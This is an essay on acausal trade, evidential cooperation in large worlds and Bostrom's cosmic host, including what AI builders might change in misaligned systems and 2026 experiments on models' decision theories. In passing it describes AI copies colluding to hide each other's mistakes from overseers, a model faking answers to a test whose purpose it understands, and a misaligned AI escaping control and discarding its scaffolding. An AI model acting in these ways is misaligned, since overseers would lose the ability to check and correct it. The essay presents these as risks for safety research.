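Finnveden tentatively suggests preventing early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. An early AI that worked through acausal bargaining might bind itself to a bad policy, or learn something that ruled out a good one, before anyone could judge what it was doing. Yudkowsky similarly advises keeping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences, but his concern is that an AI might start serving an imagined simulator. Waiting does little harm if successors can take up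 the subject later.

The main argument against a complete ban is that an AI that had never considered commitment races might fall for the first simple argument to commit before its rivals do. Its developers would then want it to know why such haste is dangerous and what safer commitments look like. A narrower restriction makes more sense. It would stop early AIs from trying to model particular distant minds or making binding decisions about them, but still let them learn the reasons for waiting.

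### What is worth doing before then

Some actions are worth taking now even if the case for waiting is right. The first is to make it more likely that wise successors exist. Finnveden would like humanity to build a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, which he notes was already important for other reasons. Preventing an AI takeover would also help, because after a takeover there may be nobody to leave the decision to.

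The second is to avoid commitments that later people can't revise. A person persuaded by UDT may feel pressure to bind herself, or her AI, while she is still ignorant. But she can't verify any gain from doing so, and successors who follow UDT could obtain the same gain later.

Some research is also worth doing early. AIs might start making commitments to one another soon after they become able to, perhaps before anyone has solved the problems that Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni describe. Work on cooperative commitments would be useful even if no distant civilisation existed, since the AIs most likely to clash in this way may be ones that meet on Earth. Finnveden warns that careless thinking about the subject could increase the risk.

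Finally, people may need to make a few promises now because those they hope to influence will act before any successors exist. These include promises to pay early AIs for cooperating and agreements between states to share power. Forethought is most enthusiastic about the power-sharing agreements, though it thinks they would be the hardest to achieve. Both kinds of promise work through ordinary cause and effect, so someone who follows CDT can support them, and neither requires deciding what to offer a distant superintelligence.

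## What AI builders could change in the systems they make

Only the people who build AI can shape what their systems would do if they escaped human control. Most of their safety work aims at alignment, which means making an AI do what its makers intend. If that work fails and a misaligned AI seizes power, other civilisations would still be better off with some kinds of misaligned AI than with others. Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024) proposes research on "backup plans" for this case.

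Several things would have to go right before a distant civilisation gained anything. Developers would have to instil a disposition in the AI, and that disposition would have to survive the rest of training and any changes the AI later made to itself. The AI would then have to gain control of a large region of space, work out what distant civilisations want, and use some of its resources accordingly. Aliens that the AI met could benefit more directly, so a follower of CDT who cares about them could support this work too.

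### Changing what the AI wants

A spiteful AI would value frustrating what others want. Suppose an AI and an alien civilisation would each lose 10 units of resources in a war. If the AI cares only about its own resources, its net loss is 10. If it also counts each unit the aliens lose as a gain of half a unit, its net loss is only 5, and if it counts each as a gain of a full unit, its net loss is zero. Removing spite would therefore make the AI easier to settle with and less eager to carry out threats.

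Forethought cites human sadism as a sign that spite can arise naturally, and suspects that training an AI only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, makes spite more likely. Developers could add games in which both sides can gain and compare the resulting models. But if they went so far as to remove any inclination to retaliate, others would have little reason to keep their agreements with the AI.

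An AI might also refuse to compromise because of its values, for example if it regarded any division of the stars as sacrilege. Finnveden would like developers to avoid giving AIs such values, because they rule out deals that would benefit everyone. But a more flexible AI may simply give in. In the game of Chicken described earlier, an AI that always yields gets 1 whenever its rival insists, and rivals who know this will insist. Builders would want something closer to Yudkowsky's rule for splitting $10, under which the AI accepts fair offers but refuses unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable.

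Builders could also give the AI goals it can satisfy with modest resources. If four times the resources do only twice as much good by the AI's standards, a guaranteed quarter of the reachable universe is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of getting everything, whereas an AI that values every unit equally would need a guaranteed half. The more easily satisfied AI has less reason to fight, and once it has most of what it wants, it loses little by leaving a star to someone else.

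The effect of diminishing returns depends largely on which resources the AI counts. If its returns diminish with the total number of paperclips in a large world, it would value the last star within its reach about as much as the first, because those stars hold only a tiny part of the total. If it cares only about its own region, its returns can diminish there, but ECL then gives it no reason to help distant civilisations. It might still treat the aliens it meets well, but an AI that wants one galaxy could seize a hundred to make sure of keeping one.

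Some changes would aim to protect humans. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that trade with distant civilisations would lead a misaligned AI to leave humanity a small utopia. This is more likely if the AI gives up very little by sparing humans, so developers should try to avoid building an AI that wants to harm people or cares intensely about what happens on Earth over the next few years. If trade failed, it would help if the AI cared somewhat about what humans want. People might encourage this by treating AIs well, in case a misaligned AI had absorbed a sense of justice from its training.

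### Changing how the AI decides

An AI's decision theory could affect distant civilisations more than any of these goals. An AI that follows evidential decision theory and whose goal is paperclips everywhere could have a reason, through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), to use some of its resources for other values. Finnveden lists making misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as one way to benefit distant civilisations.

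The same change could make the AI easier to threaten, because an agent that responds to predictions might also respond to extortion. It could also make AIs on Earth harder to oversee. Developers may want to use one copy of an AI to check another's work, but if each copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, the copies could cooperate to hide their mistakes without exchanging a message.

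Bostrom has suggested giving an AI "porous" values, which would let the preferences of other superintelligences influence it. A distant civilisation could then gain a good deal from the AI while giving up little. But this openness would also attract anyone who wanted to exploit it, and the AI might serve a superintelligence it had only imagined. A developer who used porous values would be relying on the AI to judge correctly which distant minds exist.

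A more cautious proposal is to stop a misaligned AI from making bad decisions early on, such as entering a commitment race. Finnveden focuses on early decisions because developers can more easily affect what an AI does soon after training. Preventing such decisions would benefit any civilisation that might otherwise clash with the AI over incompatible demands. However, an AI that learned to wait might lose to rivals that had not.

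### A harmless target for threats

A surrogate goal gives people who want to threaten an AI something harmless to threaten instead. It is a special case of the safe Pareto improvements described earlier.

In the earlier example, Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000 not to. Suppose Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him, and he designs it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money and the loss of his $10,000 as equally bad. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead. Carrying out this threat would cost her the same, and the agent is equally likely to pay. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob keeps his $10,000.

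Bob's agent has to care equally about the two outcomes. Suppose it gives in to 40% of threats against Bob's savings, and Alice expects to gain $100 from each threat. If it gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, she would expect to lose $50 on each, so she would keep threatening Bob's savings. If it gave in to 50%, she would switch to threatening to burn money, but her expected gain would rise to $250 and other people might start making threats too. Even a substitute goal that works perfectly only prevents the damage from threats that fail, and Bob still pays whenever his agent gives in.

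The goal can also backfire when nobody is making a threat. If someone burned money for fun, Bob's agent might spend Bob's savings to stop them. Builders would therefore need to choose an outcome that hardly anyone would bring about for reasons other than a threat.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways to make agents built on language models react to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. The methods use prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and scaffolding (software around the model that controls the steps it takes). Scaffolding worked best, and fine-tuning also worked better than simple prompting.

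This is encouraging for businesses that want to use AI agents to negotiate, but less useful against the threats that distant superintelligences might make, because a misaligned AI that had escaped could discard its scaffolding. A goal inside the model might last longer, but the AI could remove that too if it saw it as an arbitrary addition. Forethought recommends testing whether models keep their substitute goals when they modify themselves or design successors. A distant superintelligence would also need to predict that the AI had such a goal and would keep it. If it did, a failed threat could end with it destroying something worthless instead of, for example, creating suffering minds.

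### How much ECL adds to the value of this work

Finnveden estimates that ECL makes interventions like these 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. The estimate comes from comparing benefiting our own universe-wide values by *x* units with benefiting the values of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit.

Let *v* be how much a civilisation's values overlap with ours, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let *f* be the average of *v* across civilisations. Without ECL, we should help the random civilisation only if *x* is less than *f*.

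With ECL, each choice is also evidence about what others choose. Let *c* be the strength of our acausal influence on a given civilisation. If we benefit our own values, that is evidence that others benefit theirs, which is worth *x* × *c* × *v* to us for each civilisation. If we help a random civilisation, that is evidence that others do the same, and each of them is then worth *f* × *c* to us. Adding these up across all civilisations, we should help the random one if

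*x* < *f* × (sum of *c*) / (sum of *c* × *v*).

ECL therefore multiplies the value of helping others by the fraction on the right. The top of the fraction counts all the civilisations whose choices we influence, while the bottom counts them only to the extent that they share our values. If *r* is our average influence on civilisations that don't share our values, divided by our average influence on those that do, the multiplier is

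1 + *r* × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

Finnveden puts *f* at about 18% and *r* at one third, though he feels "pretty clueless" about *r*. His figure for *f* averages two possibilities. He thinks there is a one-in-three chance that on reflection he would hold fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, and that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise, his values would be complicated products of human history, and he would value benefits to other evolved civilisations at 10% of benefits to his own values. The weighted average is (⅓ × ⅓) + (⅔ × 10%), or about 18%. These values of *f* and *r* give a multiplier of about 2.5. His range of 1.5 to 10 is a guess at where he would end up if he thought about it much more.

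The multiplier depends heavily on how much a person already cares about aliens. The table keeps *r* at one third and changes only *f*.

| Weight on a random civilisation without ECL (*f*) | Multiplier | Weight with ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 34% |
| 4% | 9 | 36% |
| 18% | 2.5 | 45% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

A high multiplier therefore doesn't mean that the work is especially valuable. Someone who starts at 1% gets a multiplier of 34 but still ends up caring less about other civilisations than someone who starts at 40%. If *r* were a tenth instead of a third, the multiplier at 18% would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5.

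The calculation also assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice, each deciding whether to give slightly more priority to aligning its AI or to making it cooperative, with about the same *x*. Finnveden finds this assumption a bit shaky but good enough for a first attempt. He does not estimate how valuable the work would be without ECL. If developers had almost no chance of changing how a misaligned AI behaves, multiplying the value of trying by 2.5 would make little difference.

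### Changes that might help or harm

The calculation so far is about cooperation with evolved civilisations. Cooperating with distant misaligned AIs could call for other changes. Forethought suggests that ECL might give us reason to empower the values of distant AIs that are sympathetic to ECL. Builders could do this by giving Earth's AI values closer to those of the distant AIs, or by making it more competent at whatever those AIs want done. It is hard to tell whether some of these changes would be good or bad, and Forethought wants more analysis of that question.

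A change that makes Earth's AI more useful to distant AIs can also make a takeover more likely. Suppose human control of our region is worth 100 units to human values, and the change raises the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, for an average loss of 1 unit. The change might gain 2 units if distant AIs help human values in return, but nothing if their choices don't correlate with ours. It is then worthwhile only if the chance of a correlation is above 50%. No one has good estimates for any of these quantities. The loss would be much smaller if a takeover was going to happen anyway, but the builders can't know that in advance.

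It is also unclear who would benefit from an AI that was sympathetic to ECL. The AI would help the agents whose choices it thought were most correlated with its own. These might be evolved civilisations with values something like ours, or they might be other misaligned AIs. In the second case, the AI would give up some of what it wanted to advance the other AIs' goals, and we would gain only if we had some reason to care about those goals.

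Finnveden adds that the universe may contain powerful agents that are neither evolved species nor misaligned AIs. If most of the effects of changing Earth's AI came through these agents, he says, his calculation would omit most of those effects.

In an idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, humans would simulate AIs that are deciding whether to hand power to an alien intelligence they have designed, a decision humans may soon face themselves. If the simulated AIs cooperated, humans might have reason to give them power in the real world. One argument for doing so is that we might be in such a simulation ourselves, and someone might reward us for cooperating. This would mean giving real power to an alien mind because it had passed a test. Forethought calls the scheme "incredibly complicated" but thinks it may have some merit.

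### What builders would give up

Working on these changes takes time away from alignment. By Finnveden's numbers, a developer should spend a month helping other civilisations only if that would do them more than about 2.2 times as much good as the month could do for the developer's own values. Without ECL, the threshold would be about 5.6 times. Forethought considers all these schemes much worse than building an AI that shares human intentions and accepts correction.

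Some of the work would serve both purposes. Forethought's favourite project is to study how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's personality. This might show how to make AIs that accept correction. If that trait proved unnatural and hard to produce, the research could still show how to avoid spite. Forethought thinks that being able to influence several such traits makes the project perhaps three times as exciting, but not a hundred times.

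Dispositions of this kind are hard to test. Developers can train a model to be generous only in situations they can set up, but they need it to stay generous after it has taken control of a region of space. Forethought worries that fine-tuning may add only a shallow fix that works in the cases tested. It is somewhat more confident in traits that appear after large changes, such as different data in the main training run, when developers haven't searched specifically for the right behaviour. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that scored best, but a model that understood the purpose of the test might fake its answers.

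The disposition would also remain if alignment succeeded. Suppose builders overestimate how strongly distant civilisations correlate with us, and make their AI give a tenth of its resources to alien values. If the AI would otherwise have served humans, humans lose that tenth and get nothing in return. Builders could reduce this risk by having the AI follow the disposition only until humans tell it not to. An aligned AI would then let people reverse the policy, while a misaligned AI that ignored them might still be generous.

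### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

Builders would want to know an AI's decision theory before trying to change it. In December 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Capability questions, such as which box evidential decision theory recommends taking, have a correct answer. Attitude questions ask what the model itself would recommend. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 post, Oesterheld and his colleagues found that models which were more likely to one-box also tended to do better on the capability questions and on general measures of ability.

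The set has since grown into a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, the current version has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. A second expert checked every answer, so a perfect model should score close to 100%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

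The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends in these cases. That doesn't mean they follow any of the theories, since a philosopher who accepts CDT can also explain what EDT recommends. Anthropic reports the same link between ability and answers that favour EDT in its system cards (documents describing new models) for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. The cause is unknown. More capable models may be better at recognising how strong the arguments for EDT are, or they may have learned more from online forums where one-boxing is popular.

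EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also tested models current in early 2026 on the smoking lesion problem. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) The models one-boxed and chose to smoke, which is the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to produce. However, an EDT agent who accepts the tickle defence would also smoke, and a model might simply repeat answers from its training data.

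Some attitude questions also measure things other than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 commentary on the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, includes one in which Alice asks an AI assistant to check a machine-learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like a follower of CDT than of EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But it might have said no because it thought that Alice hadn't asked about this, or that the matter was too minor to mention.

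### Training a model to defect against its copies

Builders may change a model's decision theory by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to train the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

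For each prompt, the experimenters generated a group of 16 attempts and scored each attempt by how well its choice did on average against the other 15. If 15 attempts cooperate and one defects, the defector scores 2 and each cooperator scores about 0.87. Training reinforces whatever scored above the group's average, so defection becomes more common. Once all 16 defect, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had kept cooperating.

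The 70 steps of training also changed the model's answers outside the games. In 1,000 samples, the model became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked 20 times before training, the model never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but it said so 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

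These stated views also shifted easily when the experimenters asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this situation. The trained model answered no all 20 times. Its reasoning suggested that it had reasoned its way to agreeing with the site's users, most of whom think cooperation is rational. A builder who asked only one version of the question could misjudge the model's views.

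The experimenters think it very unlikely that companies would train their models on games exactly like these. Training with several agents could still have a similar, perhaps much weaker, effect, and there may be far more of that kind of training. They don't know how large the effect would be, and they say later training might easily reverse it. For comparison, they also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and both chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

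The experiment is better evidence than a questionnaire because it tracks both what a model does and what it says. But we can't infer how a model would treat another civilisation from its defecting to earn points in training. With another civilisation, it would have to judge for itself whether the other side reasoned similarly.

### Cosmic-host questions under different constitutions

Some of the 2026 tests deal more directly with distant civilisations. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* examines whether written principles can make language models favour the wishes of Bostrom's cosmic host. The experimenter began with 37 principles modelled on an early constitution Anthropic had published for its AI. Six AI delegates proposed amendments. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower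 of the Kyoto School and a representative of the cosmic host. An AI then combined their proposals into constitutions that gave the cosmic host either a 10% or a 90% probability of existing.

Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model under test had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. It answered with no constitution and then with one in its prompt, usually three times for each scenario.

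With no constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 put human welfare first in 53% of its answers, chose to reduce suffering in 40% and followed cosmic norms in 7%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was about 20 percentage points more likely to put human welfare first. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed cosmic norms most often, in 18% of its answers. When the experimenter asked which option mattered least, almost every model except Gemini chose cosmic norms.

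The 90% constitution affected three Claude models differently. The table shows the changes in percentage points, which may not sum to exactly zero because of rounding.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 moved away from human welfare, but mainly towards reducing suffering. Opus 4.6 moved by only three points, or about three answers out of 90 (three runs of 30 scenarios). Gemini 3 Pro was much easier to steer. Its share of cosmic answers rose by 17 points under the 90% constitution and fell by 15 under the 10% one. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaned less towards cosmic norms to begin with, and its share of cosmic answers rose by 12 points.

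A constitution can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The 90% constitution favoured cooperation with distant minds but gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering. In one scenario, following cosmic norms meant accepting intense suffering among trillions of simulated beings. Several models that had chosen this with no constitution rejected it after reading one meant to make them more cosmically minded. Builders who wrote such principles into an AI might also get results they didn't intend.

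The experimenter then tried a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and asked the model only to choose policies that would suit many agents in different positions. Gemini 3 Pro's cosmic answers rose by 25 points over the baseline, more than under the 90% constitution. This suggests the model was responding to the reasoning about policies and not just to talk of aliens. But the new constitution also dropped the rule about suffering, which might explain some of the rise.

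*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* reports that the experimenter gave the models 81 attitude questions from the 2024 dataset to check whether they were reasoning about decision theory. Under the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards EDT, and Opus 4.5's moved 12. Opus 4.5 became noticeably more favourable to EDT, the theory behind ECL, but hardly more willing to follow cosmic norms. A builder therefore could not count on making an AI more considerate by changing its decision theory.

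Human concerns also appeared in longer conversations. The experimenter told one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be somewhat sympathetic to the cosmic host and another to criticise the idea. The sympathetic copy had essentially conceded by about the 24th turn, and both came to insist on human oversight. Gemini's proposals were more adventurous, but it still defended the boldest ones by how well they would help humanity survive. It also identified a danger in deferring to the cosmic host and named this danger the "False God Exploit".

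These answers may reflect each company's safety training more than what a superintelligence would want. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* acknowledges that the samples are small, that AIs wrote both the scenarios and the constitutions, and that a model might be matching patterns instead of reasoning. Giving Gemini a constitution with the same length and structure but scrambled content would help separate these explanations. If its answers shifted just as much, the reasoning in the original constitution probably wasn't responsible.

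A model that reasons well might still act differently when something is at stake. A model gives up nothing by choosing a generous option in a story, whereas a misaligned AI would have to give up resources it could otherwise use. The project's website describes two strategic games intended to test whether a constitution changes what models do. These are still games, though, and the constitution is only text in a prompt, which an AI that had escaped its developers could stop using.

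## Bostrom's argument for respecting cosmic norms

The constitutions in those tests described how an AI might defer to a cosmic host, but not why anyone should want it to. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues for such deference through a chain of claims.

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may care about what happens in regions it doesn't directly control, which may include ours.
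3. It may be able to influence those regions indirectly.
4. Its members may share norms.
5. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
6. We therefore have reason to build superintelligence that respects them too.

The arguments for the first claim are mostly arguments that the world is large or that a simulator exists, though Bostrom also counts gods as possible members of the host. An entity belongs to the host because of its power, whether or not its preferences are good.

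If civilisations are rare, perhaps no member can reach our region. Even a simulator with complete power over our world might choose not to use that power. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could guarantee it by injecting the child with a serum, but they might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy while still hoping the child will choose the farm.

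A member of the host might care about places beyond its control because it cares about whoever lives there. It might also want people on Earth to act in a certain way because it expects another member to predict their behaviour and respond to it. The host could influence us from a distance, as in acausal trade, by basing what it does in places we care about on its predictions of our behaviour.

Members might share norms because they develop in similar ways. Advanced societies that can consult AI advisers and redesign themselves may end up with similar values, and AIs that escape their makers' control may mostly have similar goals. Members might also coordinate by meeting or modelling one another. Even members in conflict could support a common rule, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. But Bostrom allows that the host may be divided, or its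 members may have nothing to do with one another.

### Prudential and moral reasons

The prudential reason to respect these norms is that the host might affect us or things we care about. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, the earlier draft that introduced the cosmic host, Bostrom (2022) gives the example of a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. The worker should still pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because the senior manager's wishes influence what the junior manager does. A superintelligence on Earth could be like the junior manager if it had power over us and took its norms from the host.

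Bostrom also suggests three moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms. One is that they may be part of morality itself. In the 2022 draft, he describes a society's moral norms as the rules its members would apply if someone corrected their simpler mistakes. If people condemn someone only because they themselves have the facts wrong, that person has not broken a norm. Families, professions and nations all have norms, and he thinks the host's norms may form the highest level. Its members may have corrected far more of their mistakes than we have.

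The ordinary duty to cooperate is another reason to respect cosmic norms. Suppose several passengers share a sleeping compartment on a train, and all but one have asked to keep the window open. The remaining passenger has a reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to close it against their wishes. Similarly, a guest should usually follow the rules of the house, and a new immigrant may have a duty to obey a mildly harmful law even if nobody would notice a violation.

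Finally, the host may be a better judge of right and wrong than humans are. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, Bostrom sees no reason to think that humans, with their troubled history, know more about it than beings that surpass them in almost every other area of knowledge.

Each ground has a weakness. The first requires a contested view of what morality is. The second is clearest when we know what others have asked for, but we know of no request from the host. The third supports deferring to what the host believes about morality, which may differ from what it wants, just as a misaligned AI could understand ethics perfectly and still prefer to make paperclips.

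### A modest member of a wider order

Bostrom concludes that builders should aim to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen". It would respect the host's norms as it grew more powerful, cooperate widely and contribute to the common good. The norms might let it keep some of its resources for its own purposes.

A good citizen would also accept that it can't decide for itself how much influence it deserves. The cosmic order might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of available energy, and Bostrom thinks we should not insist on the rule we find fairest. If members of the host were fighting, a good citizen might offer aid and propose settlements, as a neutral country does, though clumsy meddling could make things worse.

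Bostrom's 2022 draft also guesses that the norms require us to avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate when everyone can gain, and be willing to listen. It guesses that we should also secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. Bostrom would like the AI to look after its human makers as well, but thinks a small amount of resources may do a lot for them. An AI that is a good cosmic citizen could therefore give up things that an AI devoted only to humans would keep for them.

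Bostrom thinks the host might be content for builders to leave all this to wiser successors, but only if those successors would be inclined to follow its norms. Better-informed successors would probably see any lasting prudential reason to comply, but they might lack the moral motivation. Some prudential reasons might also disappear once they knew their own position. He therefore thinks it may matter to the host whether we steer towards successors who would comply.

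Bostrom also warns against trying too hard to get the best result for ourselves. The host may judge how we reached a decision as well as what we decided, and it might consider game theory morally suspect. This makes the prudential argument awkward to use, because someone who respects the norms only to earn a reward may be breaking them.

### Why the host might not want us to wait

Humans can do little for the host at present. We don't know its norms, have little motivation to follow them, and have almost no power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could probably work out the norms more reliably and apply them to a much larger region. Bostrom therefore thinks the host may want us to build one.

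An AI that fully shared the host's aims would be a safe addition, since it would shut itself down if it concluded the host would prefer it not to exist. An AI that merely cooperated could still be a useful trading partner. But the host might prefer no superintelligence here to a quarrelsome one.

This could give the host a view on how soon we should build superintelligence. Bostrom tentatively thinks the passage of time matters little in itself, because a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. But a host that cared about individual humans might mind that around 60 million die each year. The number of digital minds is also growing so quickly that pausing for a year just before superintelligence could more than double the years such minds live before it arrives. If we are in a simulation, delay could increase or reduce the resources needed to run it, depending on when the simulators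 plan to stop it.

He thinks it matters more that a delay might prevent superintelligence from ever being built. New weapons could destroy humanity first, or a government could use AI to censor dissent and detect disloyal thoughts so effectively that nothing ever changed again. We might not notice the decisive moment, just as a supertanker's crew might not notice that the engine had failed while the ship was still coasting. Bostrom accepts that a race could also end in a war that destroys everything, but he thinks most delays would make permanent failure more likely.

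Some delays are riskier than others in this respect. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its rivals learns how to build superintelligence and voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban the running of all advanced models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. The developer's pause will end by the time its rivals catch up. The global ban could last much longer than planned, because opinion may harden and the agencies that enforce it may grow stronger.

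The comparison concerns the risk of never building superintelligence, but a pause can also improve what people build. Suppose, for example, that there is a 95% chance that humans will build superintelligence, and a 60% chance that it will be a good citizen if they do. The chance of getting a good citizen is then 57%. Now suppose a pause raises the 60% to 70%. If it also lowers the 95% to 90%, the chance of getting a good citizen rises to 63%, but if it lowers the 95% to 80%, that chance falls to 56%. A host that wanted only a good citizen would welcome the pause in the first case and oppose it in the second.

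Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ranks pauses similarly without considering aliens, simulations or acausal trade. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. Delay matters a great deal to them, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent many later deaths. Even so, a pause of months or a few years is often best in his models once developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test the system itself.

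He again finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work. A government moratorium might push research into the military, and a strictly enforced international ban might become permanent. But leads in 2026 were only a few months, so a developer had less time to pause than the 2024 example assumes. He also sees some promise in an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

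A person can therefore accept Bostrom's ranking of pauses without believing in a cosmic host. People who think a superintelligence built soon would kill everyone will still reject the ranking, because they want a long global ban.

### What Bostrom leaves open about alignment

Bostrom doesn't know whether building superintelligence later would make it more acceptable to the host. More time might let researchers solve alignment. But building it earlier might leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap in ability, which could make the transition easier to control.

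It is also unclear whether the host would want us to align AI with human wishes. It might, partly because human wishes are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI that served them might compromise readily. If alignment failures tend to produce AIs with large and conflicting demands, the host would have reason to hope that we succeed. But if most of its members are products of such failures, and those failures all lead to the same goal, they may welcome another AI that shares it.

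Two AIs can also have goals that sound the same without helping each other. If every existing superintelligence wants a high reward for itself, another AI that wants the same for itself won't help them. They might prefer us to build one that wants them to get high rewards. Bostrom adds that an AI satisfied with modest resources may be technically easier to make than one that fully shares human aims, and the host might be content with such an AI. The argument therefore gives builders more reason to make an AI cooperative than to make it serve humans.

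### Indifferent, hidden and unfamiliar minds

A critic of the draft argued in 2026 that its assumptions build on one another, so the argument fails if any of them is false. If each of the first five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. Bostrom could repeat the 2022 draft's point that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation working is worth some investment. This is reasonable if the investment is small and harmless, but less so if acting on a mistaken idea of the norms could do damage.

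Many advanced civilisations may not want to influence anyone. They might consider it wrong to interfere, or not worth the trouble when messages take thousands of years. Some might hide because they expect strangers to attack. In 1964, the writer Stanisław Lem considered the possibility that advanced civilisations merge into their surroundings, and Anders Sandberg and two colleagues later suggested that they might sleep for billions of years until a cooler universe made computing more efficient.

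Bostrom doesn't need all of them to take part. Even if most members of a civilisation preferred to stay put, a splinter group could settle other galaxies, and such groups could end up with most of the resources. This is a good reply to the objection that there would be no host. But the host's members might then belong to it only because they tend to expand, and have no special wisdom. If they were also a small minority of advanced civilisations, their preferences would have a weaker moral claim on us.

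The critic also questions whether alien minds would reason as the argument requires. Members can coordinate by modelling one another only if they have fairly stable preferences and choose in ways that others can follow. Octopuses solve problems without developing our kind of technology, and human language may have resulted from a very unlikely step in evolution. An alien species could be well adapted to its world and have nothing like our idea of a moral reason.

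One possible reply is that civilisations able to manage whole galaxies would have to plan, and would probably rely on advanced AI. Their AI systems might face similar practical problems and arrive at similar ways of governing. This makes it plausible that they would share some methods, but it is much weaker evidence that they would share moral views, since two civilisations can both be well run and have entirely different goals.

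### Rules that the strong impose

The critic defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to follow and that they uphold through mutual restraint or enforcement. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination rather than a norm. This distinction matters for the fifth claim because we may have a strong prudential reason to obey a dominant power, but its dominance gives us no moral reason to do so.

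Bostrom considers a similar worry in the 2022 draft, that his account of morality lets the strong do as they please. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise even when the powerful have more say. A faction of the elite might promise such protection to win popular support against its rivals, or powerful people might care about the weak. At the cosmic level, he imagines a welfare norm that grants weaker civilisations some influence, or a generous member that gives us some of its own influence.

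These things are possible, but the comparison with human politics is imperfect. An elite faction needs the people whose support it seeks, while a host spread across galaxies would need very little from humans. Humans can mainly offer their influence over what kind of superintelligence is created on Earth, and they may lose that influence once it exists.

Bostrom also considers a society that accepts the rule "might makes right". Its members could be saying something true in their own language when they state the rule, but that wouldn't make it true in ours, because our word "right" may refer to something fixed that their customs can't change. This would prevent the powerful from deciding what is right, but it weakens his suggestion that cosmic norms are part of morality, because if another society's customs can't change what we mean by "right", it isn't obvious that the host's customs can.

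### Norms that nobody can find

Civilisations that never meet can share norms only if they develop in similar ways, can reason about one another or answer to some higher power. The critic considers acausal coordination the most speculative way for norms to form, because the correlations between very different minds may be too weak. Bostrom lists several alternatives: some civilisations may eventually meet, simulators may have power over many worlds at once, and a civilisation might dislike the thought that others would disapprove of acts like its own, even if those others never learned what it had done.

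Even after contact, neighbours who wait thousands of years for an answer can't bargain in detail, so their rules would have to be simple and last a very long time. They might be able to check only what happened near a shared border.

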